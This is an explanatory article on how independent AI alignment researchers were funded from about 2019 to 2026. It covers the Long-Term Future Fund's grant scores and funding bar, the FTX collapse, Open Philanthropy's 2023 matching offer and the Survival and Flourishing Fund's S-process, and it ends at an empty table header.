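# Funding for independent AI alignment researchers since 2023

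## How independent alignment researchers were paid before the 2023 shortfall

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and above all to prevent disasters from systems far more capable than people. Most work at an AI company, a university or a non-profit research organisation. Independent researchers do the same kind of work without an employer or host institution, usually on a personal grant. Much of the money has come from donors close to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which collected donations and distributed them as small grants, was central to funding independent researchers from 2017 until its closure was announced in August 2026.

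### Working without an employer

John Wentworth got his first alignment grant in late 2019, after leaving a job as a data scientist. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he first defines "independent" as self-employed, meaning that researchers choose what to work on and have to persuade someone to pay for it. In a stricter sense, they also set their own agenda rather than follow a mentor's. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He argues that because alignment has no agreed framework, the field needs people who are not committed to the plans of existing organisations.

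Many people worked independently because they could not get a job. When managers of the Long-Term Future Fund took questions from the public in December 2020, one participant argued that entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about a person's ability. Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair two months later, agreed. Adam Gleave, another manager, largely agreed too, but he thought it hard to do great work alone. He saw most grants for independent work as a bridge to a job, because they let people build a portfolio that a cautious employer could judge. Other managers worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people who meant to stay independent. These views rested on impressions, and as late as 2023 the fund had no public data on what became of people several years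 after a retraining grant.

Independent researchers also face difficulties that a stipend doesn't solve. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes the freedom to work each day on whatever seems most important, but also the difficulty of choosing a direction, fighting procrastination alone and not knowing whether another grant will follow.

### What a grant paid for

Most of a typical grant was a stipend, which took the place of a salary for a self-employed researcher. Smaller grants covered computing, equipment, courses or travel. A few entries in *April 2023*, the LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), show how wide the range was.

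| Recipient | Purpose | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Research on applications of "natural abstraction", a theory of how minds form concepts | 1 year | $180,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical theory of alignment (half of her stipend) | 2 years | $100,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | Study of the internal workings of a small decision-making model | 6 months | $50,000 |
| Iván Godoy | Full-time retraining and research, and starting a local group in Buenos Aires | 6 months | $6,000 |
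| Andrei Alexandru | Computing for an interpretability challenge | not stated | $11,300 |
| Smitha Milli | Attendance at a symposium in Oxford | not stated | $1,500 |

Stipends often lasted six months. Managers often started from 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live. For someone who could earn $120,000 a year at a company, the starting figure was $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. Managers usually left requests close to that figure unchanged and considered adjusting those far from it, more often down than up. The aim was to let people afford the move without attracting applicants who mainly wanted easy money.

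A grant was worth less than a salary of the same size, however, because the LTFF gave its grantees no health insurance, office or administrative help. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover such things. Applicants could include some of these costs in their budgets. For example, a grant of $115,411 to a five-person team under the researcher Alexander Turner included office space and travel as well as stipends.

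### One application from proposal to renewal

Jay Bailey was a software engineer with three and a half years' experience and almost no background in machine learning when he asked the LTFF to pay for about six months of retraining. He describes the application in *Reflections on my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant*. The official guidance was to spend one or two hours on the form if the applicant already had a plan. Bailey spent somewhat longer on the plan and days deciding how much to ask for. He proposed 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor, and said he did not expect to get the highest amount. The fund gave him 75%, plus money for tutoring and computing. The payout list records the grant as $79,120 in June 2022.

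Researchers could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at any time, because it had replaced its three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000 and sometimes more. It could pay individuals directly and did not require them to live in the United States or Britain. Someone with only a rough idea could ask for a few weeks of funding to develop a full proposal, according to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*.

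The form was short because applicants did much of their persuading outside it. Wentworth, summarising Habryka's view, gives three ways to convince a manager. An applicant could write a proposal that showed a grasp of the alignment problem, which few managed, provide a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, or point to public writing, typically on the forum LessWrong, that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on their writing. He did not think a doctorate was necessary, but his list favours people who already know the community or have had time to write for it unpaid.

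One manager, the "principal investigator", then took charge of the application and weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. As the Long-Term Future Fund explained to donors in 2023, this manager gave a score from −5 to +5, others could add theirs, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. Managers could recommend work even if they disliked the research direction. Habryka had long been unexcited by Turner's choice of topics, but he recommended $220,000 for a year of Turner's work because it kept producing more insight than he had expected. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, thought a job at a safety organisation would generally be more productive than independent research. He encouraged Joseph Bloom to apply for such jobs, but thought Bloom would probably not get one and recommended his grant.

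The threshold is the fund's *funding bar*, the lowest expected value at which a funder will still make a grant. Suppose three managers score a proposal 3, 2 and 2, an average of about 2.3. The LTFF's bar was 2.0 until November 2022, when it rose to 2.5, so the fund would have accepted this proposal before the change but not after it. The scores were less exact than they look, because managers scored carefully only near the bar and mostly asked how likely a grant was to clear it, rather than how much good each dollar would do.

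Funders can pay an approved grant directly to a person, but some grants go through a *fiscal sponsor*, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without charitable status. Foundations often find it easier to pay another charity than an individual, and government agencies generally prefer institutions that know their paperwork. The LTFF relied on the same arrangement. EA Funds was a fiscally sponsored project of the Effective Ventures charities, so a gift to the LTFF was legally a gift to them. The organisation AI Safety Support did a similar job for Bailey on a small scale. It held his tutoring and computing money and gave him a card to spend it with, which kept that part of the grant free of tax.

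Grants could be renewed but usually were not, because the fund favored long shots. The ARM Fund, a related fund at EA Funds, compares this approach in *Our grantmaking process* to venture capital, where a few successes pay for many failures. Such a funder backs unproven people and stops paying when the bet has clearly failed. The managers said in 2020 that they would renew a grant if the applicant had made strong progress and independent work was still the best option for them, and Gleave added that the bar tended to be higher the second time. Some people did get several grants. Turner received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022 before his full-year stipend. Bailey hoped for a job as a research engineer, with a second grant as his fallback.

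### The main funders in 2022

The LTFF provided a small share of AI safety funding. The largest philanthropic funder was Open Philanthropy, which mostly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It mainly funded organisations, though it also offered individuals grants for changing career. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also gave mostly to organisations. The LTFF's grants were typically smaller and better suited to individuals. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 at the LTFF.

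Open Philanthropy, the larger funder, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so unaffiliated researchers who relied on the LTFF also relied indirectly on Open Philanthropy.

Total spending is only roughly known. An overview of the field from mid-2023, since revised, estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the LTFF about $4.3 million. It also estimates that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, by multiplying guessed team sizes by salaries and doubling the result to cover overheads. The figures include some double counting, but the proportions are probably about right, with the LTFF, the fund best suited to individuals, accounting for around a twentieth of what the three philanthropic funders spent.

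The FTX Future Fund was a fourth large source for most of 2022. It drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, opened in February and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By its first public update, it had mainly tested two funding models, an open call for applications and a regranting programme, which gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement (FTX Future Fund, 2022). More than 100 people received budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. A regrantor with $200,000 might hear of a promising researcher and recommend $40,000 for six months' work. The fund's staff would check the proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically answer within 72 hours.

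Regranting was a far more important source of small sums than the open call. By June 2022 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments, 110 of them under $50,000 and 60 of them in AI. The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 awards, six of them under $50,000. But the fund kept its list of regrantors private, so a researcher outside their circles had no obvious way to reach one.

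### The FTX collapse

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

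A person familiar with the Future Fund told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). Most of that money was not for alignment. The fund had committed $132 million by June 2022, of which about $20 million was for AI. If the unpaid grants had the same mix, AI projects lost roughly $14 million, a little more than the LTFF recommended for all causes from January 2022 to April 2023.

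*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes how the collapse affected Korbinian Kettnaker, who had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other money. He found none and left the next day. An unaffiliated researcher in the same position would have had no institution to hold their place and could only have applied for other funding.

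People who had already received their money worried instead that they might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, creditors may be able to recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and FTX had two years to make such a claim. One grantee told Howcroft about trying to return more than $150,000. A lawyer who had heard from about a dozen recipients said none had received a formal demand and many planned to wait.

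### The LTFF's record, January 2022 to April 2023

The LTFF now had more applicants, and the field around it had less money. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Applications had begun to grow well before FTX failed, so the collapse explains only part of the increase. At the end of 2022 the managers raised the bar for funding from 2.0 to 2.5. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar.

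The rise in the funding bar affected beginners most. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, described a common kind of applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university, with some signs of ability and commitment but nothing exceptional, who wants a stipend for a project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers do not. He judged that the median such application fell just above the old bar and a bit below the new one.

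Over the sixteen months, the LTFF recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 50.0% of the applications it assessed in full, or 37.4% when those rejected without a full assessment are included. Both rates cover biosecurity projects, forecasting, student groups and new organisations as well as alignment researchers. They may also slightly overstate an applicant's chances. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, or 30%. Pending or withdrawn applications may account for the difference.

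The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took a median of 29 days to reply to applicants, but some waited much longer. Bergal acknowledged this in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written when she stepped down as chair, and gave the mean over the fund's whole history as 54 days. EA Funds had one full-time employee, and the LTFF's managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs. That had been workable in 2020, when the fund made 34 grants. After FTX failed, Bergal wrote, there were more applications, each decision was harder and mattered more, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. She thought the fund had become markedly less reliable in those eight months. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and was asking donors for at least $10 million.

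## The Long-Term Future Fund runs short, 2023

Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly half of the LTFF's income in 2022. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with matching funds. For six months, it would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million. It offered the same terms to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that paid for projects in the effective altruism community. The number of independent researchers the LTFF could support now depended on how much it could raise from the public, which was then giving about $120,000 a month.

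### Why Open Philanthropy and EA Funds separated

The two organisations shared a good deal of staff. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's chair, had also worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021. Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, worked there too. Claire Zabel, who supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and sat on the board of the British charity that housed it. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. Parikh recalled several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in funding decisions than he or Open Philanthropy's evaluator of EA Funds thought necessary.

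Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation earlier in 2023, and Parikh welcomed it. After the FTX Future Fund shut down, small projects depended more heavily on a single funder. Parikh hoped people would disagree with Open Philanthropy more readily if someone else could pay them, and he wanted the freedom to fund work it considered less promising. Each side also wanted to limit how much the other's actions could harm it. Open Philanthropy was partly concerned about its reputation, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linchuan Zhang and Parikh.

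Zabel gave Open Philanthropy's reasons in a separate statement. She wanted the two funds to rely less on Open Philanthropy's opinion, and to have time to find other supporters without turning away strong applicants. The match would also increase the influence of outside donors who had looked at the funds and liked them. She cautioned that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, although the funds had often supported projects that Open Philanthropy thought valuable but had not found itself.

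Some readers suspected that Open Philanthropy had come to value the fund less. Michael St Jules, commenting on the forum, compared the match to a last large grant to a programme that a funder plans to drop. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for work on the long-term future, and about half of its earlier grants would no longer qualify. He thought the LTFF might have fallen below the new bar too. Parikh had argued that Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer to match donations were evidence that it valued the fund. Zabel's statement fits either reading, because she also wrote about conserving Open Philanthropy's support for the projects it thought best.

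To complete the separation, Daniel stepped down as chair at the start of August and Bergal planned to do so by October, but neither fund had a replacement ready.

### What the match required

Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Other donors had to give $1.75 million to release the full match, for a total of $5.25 million. Donations beyond that were not matched. The offer excluded anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel feared that matching such gifts would make the funds more dependent on the existing large donors.

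The match also meant that a small donation from the public led Open Philanthropy to give the fund more. Under the earlier fixed grant, the same donation might have led Open Philanthropy to give the fund that much less and spend the money elsewhere.

Parikh estimated that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on applications that deserved funding. With the match, donations at the recent rate would provide $360,000 a month, leaving a gap of $640,000. He calculated that the public could close the gap by giving another $213,000 a month, but he overlooked the cap on the match. Open Philanthropy would have had to contribute about $4 million over the six months, which was more than the cap allowed. On 29 August, he and Zhang published a public appeal that took the cap into account. They asked donors for about $2.7 million for the LTFF, which together with the match would cover $6 million in grants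 and $200,000 in running costs.

| Stage | From donors | From Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected over six months without an appeal | $0.72M | $1.44M | $2.16M |
| Raised or firmly promised by 13 September | $1.1M | $2.2M | $3.3M |
| Needed to fill the match | $1.75M | $3.5M | $5.25M |
| Target of the appeal | $2.7M | $3.5M | $6.2M |

Two weeks after the appeal, Zhang wrote that the LTFF was no longer very short of money for that period. Even so, $3.3 million would pay for only about $550,000 of grants a month, a little over half of what he and Parikh wanted to spend. On 21 December he reported that donors had filled the LTFF's match, more than a month before the deadline. The fund had therefore secured at least $5.25 million, leaving it at most $950,000 short of its target. The EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and Zhang expected it to miss the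 rest.

Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on its own grants for the long-term future, so the offer was most attractive to donors who already thought the LTFF spent money much better than Open Philanthropy did. Zhang worked through two cases. If a donor thinks that a dollar does 90% as much good at Open Philanthropy as at the LTFF, moving $2 to the LTFF gains the equivalent of 20 cents, and a matched $1 donation is worth $1.20. If the donor puts the figure at 10%, the same move gains $1.80, and the donation is worth $2.80.

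### How a smaller budget raised the bar

The LTFF spread its spending over a few months but generally did not save from one year to the next, because its managers thought donors and large foundations were better placed to invest money and decide when to spend it. The fund therefore had little in reserve when donations dropped, and its funding bar rose within months. In the summer of 2023, the average score an application needed went from 2.5 to 2.9. Before this increase, the managers had put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the applications that passed the bar, Bergal and colleagues reported.

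The Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional grants at several budgets to show donors what their money would buy. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest. With $7.5 million to spend over six months, the fund could return to its old minimum score of 2.0, and with $5 million it could keep the minimum at 2.5. With $1 million, about what it then had in reserves and firm promises, the minimum would rise above 2.9. Parikh and Zhang created the fictional grants by picking applications at random from each score band and blending their details to protect the applicants.

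The table below uses six of these fictional applicants to represent a small pool. Their costs come from the fund and their order follows its bands, but the scores are invented to fit those bands.

| Applicant and request | Cost | Score | Budget of $350,000 | Budget of $190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, one year of independent research | $55,000 | 3.8 | funded | funded |
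| Machine-learning PhD, one year on a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 | 3.2 | funded | funded |
| Physics PhD student, four months to move into AI safety | $7,500 | 3.0 | funded | funded |
| Recent master's graduate, nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 | 2.6 | funded | rejected |
| Computer science PhD whose earlier retraining grant led to little, one year on a new topic | $85,000 | 2.2 | funded | rejected |
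| Junior software engineer, six months of alignment research at a well-known institution | $40,000 | 1.8 | rejected | rejected |

The fund works down the list until it runs out of money. With $350,000, it can pay the first five applicants, who cost $342,500 together, and anyone scoring 2.2 or more gets a grant. With $190,000, it can pay only the first three, who cost $182,500, and the lowest successful score rises to 3.0. The master's graduate's proposal and the managers' opinion of it are the same in both cases.

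Researchers near the start of their careers lost out first. The typical recent graduate Zhang described was already slightly below the bar of 2.5, and further below a bar of 2.9. More dedication, a longer record or signs of unusual talent could still get such an applicant funded. Applicants with little to show for a first grant were also in a weak position. People with a relevant doctorate and strong recommendations were more likely to be funded, as were some very small requests, such as the physicist's $7,500.

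Zhang thought that working alone did not in itself count against an applicant. A reader asked whether three people who fell short individually might succeed as a group. Zhang thought this unlikely unless the group gave them better mentors or had shown that it kept its members on track. He guessed that the fund had, if anything, slightly favoured individuals in the past.

### Evidence that the fund turned good applicants away

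Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had recently joined as a guest manager, assessed a batch of AI safety applications that summer. He wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the LTFF could use another $2–3 million. Linch and calebp added that, at current funding, the fund was on course to support a much smaller share. Chan's estimate is first-hand but reflects one manager's judgement of one batch.

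Oliver Habryka wrote that many participants in SERI MATS, a programme that paired aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, had applied for money to continue the projects they had begun there. He considered these applications better than usual and very urgent. He described the next $1.3 million of grants as among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he had reservations about the LTFF's future and was unsure about the value of giving it more than about $2 million.

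The shortage seemed to extend beyond one fund. In July John Wentworth, who was living on an LTFF grant, published *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. He wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than promising people to give it to, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new programme, had received far more worthwhile applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF was short as well. He expected grantmakers to lose interest in retraining and in beginners, and suggested that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and described his evidence as mostly word of mouth. An LTFF manager confirmed in the comments that the fund needed money, but this did not show that the whole field was short.

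Other commenters doubted that money was the real limit. One said that Open Philanthropy staff had told them at a conference that they lacked qualified people to assess AI safety grants. That would particularly hurt independent researchers, because checking a $10,000 request from an unknown person can take as much work as checking a $1 million request from an established organisation. Open Philanthropy was much richer than the LTFF, so it could be short of staff while the LTFF was short of cash.

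Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that the Long-Term Future Fund approved 159 of 825 applications in those eleven months, or 19.3%. In the previous sixteen months, it had approved 37.4%. A rough count for the calendar year 2023 gives a similar rate of 22%, with 196 grants from about 911 applications.

The higher bar is the most likely explanation for this fall, because the evidence doesn't fit an influx of hopeless applications. Among applications that the managers assessed in full, the acceptance rate dropped from 50.0% to 23.7%. The share they dismissed without a full assessment also shrank, from about a quarter to just under a fifth. The published counts don't show an increase in volume either. The fund dealt with 75 applications a month in this period, compared with 90 a month received in early 2023. The managers also believed that the quality of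 applications had risen. Recommended grants fell from about $810,000 a month to about $570,000. Like the earlier figures, these cover every cause the LTFF supported, not only alignment.

Late in the year the managers also described fictionalized versions of some applications they had narrowly rejected. In one, a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months retraining in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. In another, a researcher asked for $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models, after a smaller LTFF grant that the managers considered fairly successful. The fund's bar for grants had peaked around September 2023. By the spring of 2024 it was back to roughly its level of early 2023, and Zhang and colleagues expected applications like these to pass narrowly.

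### Whether the marginal grants were worth making

Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) answered questions from donors and applicants in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. One anonymous participant asked why Open Philanthropy did not pay for the waiting projects if they were as good as Habryka believed, given that the LTFF's chair worked there.

Bergal replied that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She guessed that the grants Habryka had in mind were mostly for direct work on AI safety, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application process at the time, although it might fund some of the SERI MATS participants by other means. Only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on grants for technical safety research. Habryka thought that if the LTFF's applicants all went to Open Philanthropy, most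 would either wait many months or quickly be told to try the LTFF. Parikh said that Open Philanthropy also did not want to promise to look at applications the LTFF could not afford to fund. Unaffiliated researchers whom the LTFF rejected for lack of money therefore could not assume that Open Philanthropy had considered their work.

These answers explain why good projects might go unfunded, but the managers offered little besides their own judgement to show that the projects were good. Parikh and Zhang guessed that their past grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's for AI safety, called this a loose statement, and said that outside investigators were starting to evaluate old grants. They also conceded that small grants to individuals may encourage talented people to live from one application to the next when they could do more in a technology company, government or a university. The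 fund also had much less control over its grantees than an employer has over staff. The managers considered both problems inherent in this kind of funding and did not expect to solve them.

One case shows how hard it was to judge the results. For two years the LTFF had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months, and it also supported his collaborator Hoagy Cunningham. With others, they used sparse autoencoders to separate the jumbled activity inside a language model into parts that people can interpret. Zhang considered this work, together with similar research at the AI company Anthropic, among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher who saw a draft of his account objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because it alone gave enough evidence to justify others building on it. Zhang found the argument plausible but said he lacked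 the expertise to settle it. If experts could disagree this much about one of the fund's most prominent successes, donors had little chance of checking its claims about borderline applicants.

A more hostile objection came from a user of the forum LessWrong, who declined to give the fund $300,000–400,000 because they thought AI safety might in practice be a front for making AI more powerful. With the match, the gift would have brought the LTFF around $1 million. According to a later summary by Zhang and colleagues, several managers replied that they could give no strong assurance that the fund's work did more good than harm, because reliably good work is very difficult in such a speculative field.

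Donors also questioned the urgency. Parikh guessed that $100 in late August was as useful as $140 three months later, because the applications were unusually good and most donations would arrive in December. Tyler Maule found such a large difference implausible. He suggested that, since most stipends ran for six to twelve months, the fund could pay half now and the rest after the December donations arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, answered that extra money would fund more people rather than larger grants for the same people, and that promising later payment would create many problems. Maule's proposal would have helped more people start, but each would have risked never receiving the second half. FTX's grantees had learned a few months earlier that promised money might not arrive.

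### Delays in the fund's replies

Participants in the question session also complained about the fund's slow replies. One of them, Ryan Carey, called the malfunction severe. The fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, but he understood that some people waited weeks longer and had to write several times for an update. One person who applied at the end of April had sent two emails over four months without a reply. Parikh apologised. The application may have been among those on hold, and not all of the affected applicants knew about the hold.

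The managers disagreed about how far to accept the criticism. Zhang called Carey's doubts about the fund very fair. Parikh objected that he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview, another large funder. He added that the LTFF had processed over a thousand applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff. Abraham Rowe, an outsider who had raised money for many non-profits, supported Parikh and guessed that most foundations take three to six months.

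Habryka blamed the delays on a roughly fivefold increase in the volume of grants over one or two years. The published counts show that monthly applications rose only about two and a half times between late 2021 and early 2023. Another participant, Rebecca, pointed out that the increase had gone on long enough for the fund to have adapted. But the lack of money did make the delays worse. Managers were holding some applications until donations came in and trying to pass others to different funders, and Zhang was spending time on fundraising that he could have spent on replies. The higher bar also meant that borderline decisions were between better projects, so managers deliberated longer.

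The pressure affected the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Zhang said that two or three managers usually rated an application, but Habryka said that in recent months a single manager had evaluated the vast majority, with a quick check by the chair, and that the managers had hardly had time to discuss them. If an applicant's work appealed to some managers and not others, the outcome then depended heavily on which manager evaluated the application.

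Bergal thought the LTFF should return to fixed application rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a chair, within a few months. The fund did not find an outside chair. Parikh became interim chair, and Zhang, who had been working on the fund nearly full-time since late summer, joined permanently.

### Dependence on one donor

The match did not immediately reduce the LTFF's reliance on Open Philanthropy, which supplied two-thirds of the $5.25 million that a full match produced, compared with 40–45% of the fund's income in 2022. But the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution now depended on how much other donors gave, and none of its staff chaired the fund. Zhang and Parikh did not expect the separation to change their outlook on grants much, though they hoped to avoid sharing all of Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

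Open Philanthropy committed to the match for only six months and suggested that any later match might be less generous. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the bar for grants would vary more than before and depend more on individual donations. Researchers planning to live on successive six-month grants now had to allow for the bar changing between applications.

In the question session, Zhang advised people the fund had rejected to continue in their own time or look for other funding if they still believed in their project. He warned them that the fund's decisions were often wrong. He also suggested that some of them take well-paid jobs and donate, since money was scarce again.

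### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The appeal had also revealed that many people who had begun to worry about AI in 2023 had no interest in effective altruism or in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. This made it harder to raise money from them for a fund that was named after the long-term future and also paid for biosecurity and other causes. Eth and several readers argued for a fund devoted to AI safety alone, which would also suit donors within effective altruism who cared more about AI than about pandemics. Zhang and Parikh had announced in August that they planned to create one.

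The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund opened on 27 December 2023. Its organisers would have preferred to finish preparing first, but they wanted Americans to be able to donate before the tax year ended, according to the fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023). They asked supporters to mention it only privately for the time being. The fund would support technical research, policy work and training for new people, including stipends for those who needed time to learn the subject. It accepted applicants with no experience in AI safety if they showed other signs that they might do well.

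This initially changed less for applicants than for donors. The ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists no grants by the fund from this early period and presents the team's earlier work for the LTFF as its record. Largely the same people ran both funds, so a researcher whom the LTFF had just rejected would have faced many of the same evaluators at the ARM Fund.

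## Jaan Tallinn's money, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, 2023 to 2026

An independent researcher whom the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned down in 2023 could still seek funding from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF picks new evaluators for each round, so its applicants mostly face different judges from the LTFF's. But it can recommend a grant to someone working alone only if a charity has agreed to receive the money. Lightspeed Grants, an SFF offshoot that Tallinn also financed, accepted individuals but ran only once, in 2023.

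### How the S-process works

SFF and Lightspeed both chose grants with the *S-process* ("Simulation Process"), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described when announcing its grants for the second half of that year. Each evaluator draws a curve for each project, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the grant grows, because the first $50,000 may determine whether a researcher can work at all, while the next $50,000 may only buy more computing. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much the funder values each additional dollar that evaluator directs.

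The software then lets the evaluators take turns giving the next dollars to whichever project stands highest on their own curves, until the money the funder has entrusted to each of them runs out. Evaluators look at the provisional grants, argue about their disagreements and redraw their curves. The funder can also see how trusting one evaluator more and another less would change the grants, which is where the word "simulation" comes from.

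Suppose a funder has $300,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. The funder values the first $100,000 that Ana directs at 9 points, the second at 6 and the third at 2. For Ben, the values are 7, 3 and 1. The three highest values are 9, 7 and 6, so Ana directs $200,000 and Ben directs $100,000. Ana and Ben have scored three projects using the same method.

| Project | Ana, first $100,000 | Ana, second $100,000 | Ben, first $100,000 | Ben, second $100,000 |
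|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Forecasting group | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Theorist working alone | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Ana's first $100,000 goes to the interpretability team, which she gives 10 points, and Ben's $100,000 goes to the theorist, whom he gives 8. Ana's second $100,000 goes to the forecasting group, because she values it at 6 points there and only 4 with the interpretability team. Each project gets $100,000, even though Ana thinks money for the theorist would do no good. If the funder then loses confidence in Ben and cuts the value of his first $100,000 from 7 points to 1, Ana directs the whole $300,000, so the interpretability team gets $200,000 and the theorist gets nothing. Real rounds have smooth curves, many more projects and up to twelve evaluators, and the funder can still change the final amounts by hand.

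SFF designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone mildly likes. At the LTFF, scores of +4 and 0 from two managers would have averaged 2, below the bar of 2.5. Under the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can fund the project alone. That helps people with unusual research ideas, but it also means that one evaluator's mistake can produce a grant. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators publicly disowned it. SFF partly offsets this risk with a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. The simulated evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of that year's recommendations.

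### Splitting the cost between funders

Funders who like the same project have a reason to wait, since each hopes another will pay first. Lightspeed dealt with this by refunding evaluators. If four evaluators each assigned $1,000 to the same project, the project received $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The software repeated this until the refunds were close to zero.

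SFF still uses the curves, but in a newer version evaluators rank projects instead. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) introduces this version for a grant platform of the same name. Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager who had also run Lightspeed, launched the platform that summer. An evaluator might put project Alpha first, fund it until another dollar there does no more good than the first dollar for project Beta, and then fund both until the first dollar for project Gamma would do as much good. Funders can rank evaluators in the same way, or rank projects themselves.

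When two funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount they both want to give. The funder willing to give more pays the rest. If one funder has a budget of $4 million and would give a project $100,000, and another has $1 million and would give it $150,000, the first pays $80,000 and the second pays $70,000.

| Part of the grant | Funder with $4 million | Funder with $1 million | Project receives |
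|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to give | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000, which only the smaller funder wants to give | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |

The project gets $150,000, the larger of the two amounts, not their sum of $250,000. The funders' remaining $20,000 and $80,000 go to the next projects on their lists. If their wishes were swapped, the richer funder would pay $130,000 and the poorer one $20,000.

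Funders still have some reason to hold back under this rule. The smaller funder could save $70,000 by leaving the project off its list, though the project would then get only $100,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an SFF evaluator four times, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that participants can game the system to some extent, but thinks others would notice.

### The rounds from 2023 to 2026

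The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran two rounds in 2023 and has since moved to an annual cycle. The planned and final totals below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the separate announcements for 2025 and 2026. They cover every cause SFF supports.

| Round | Planned | Total | Share for AI |
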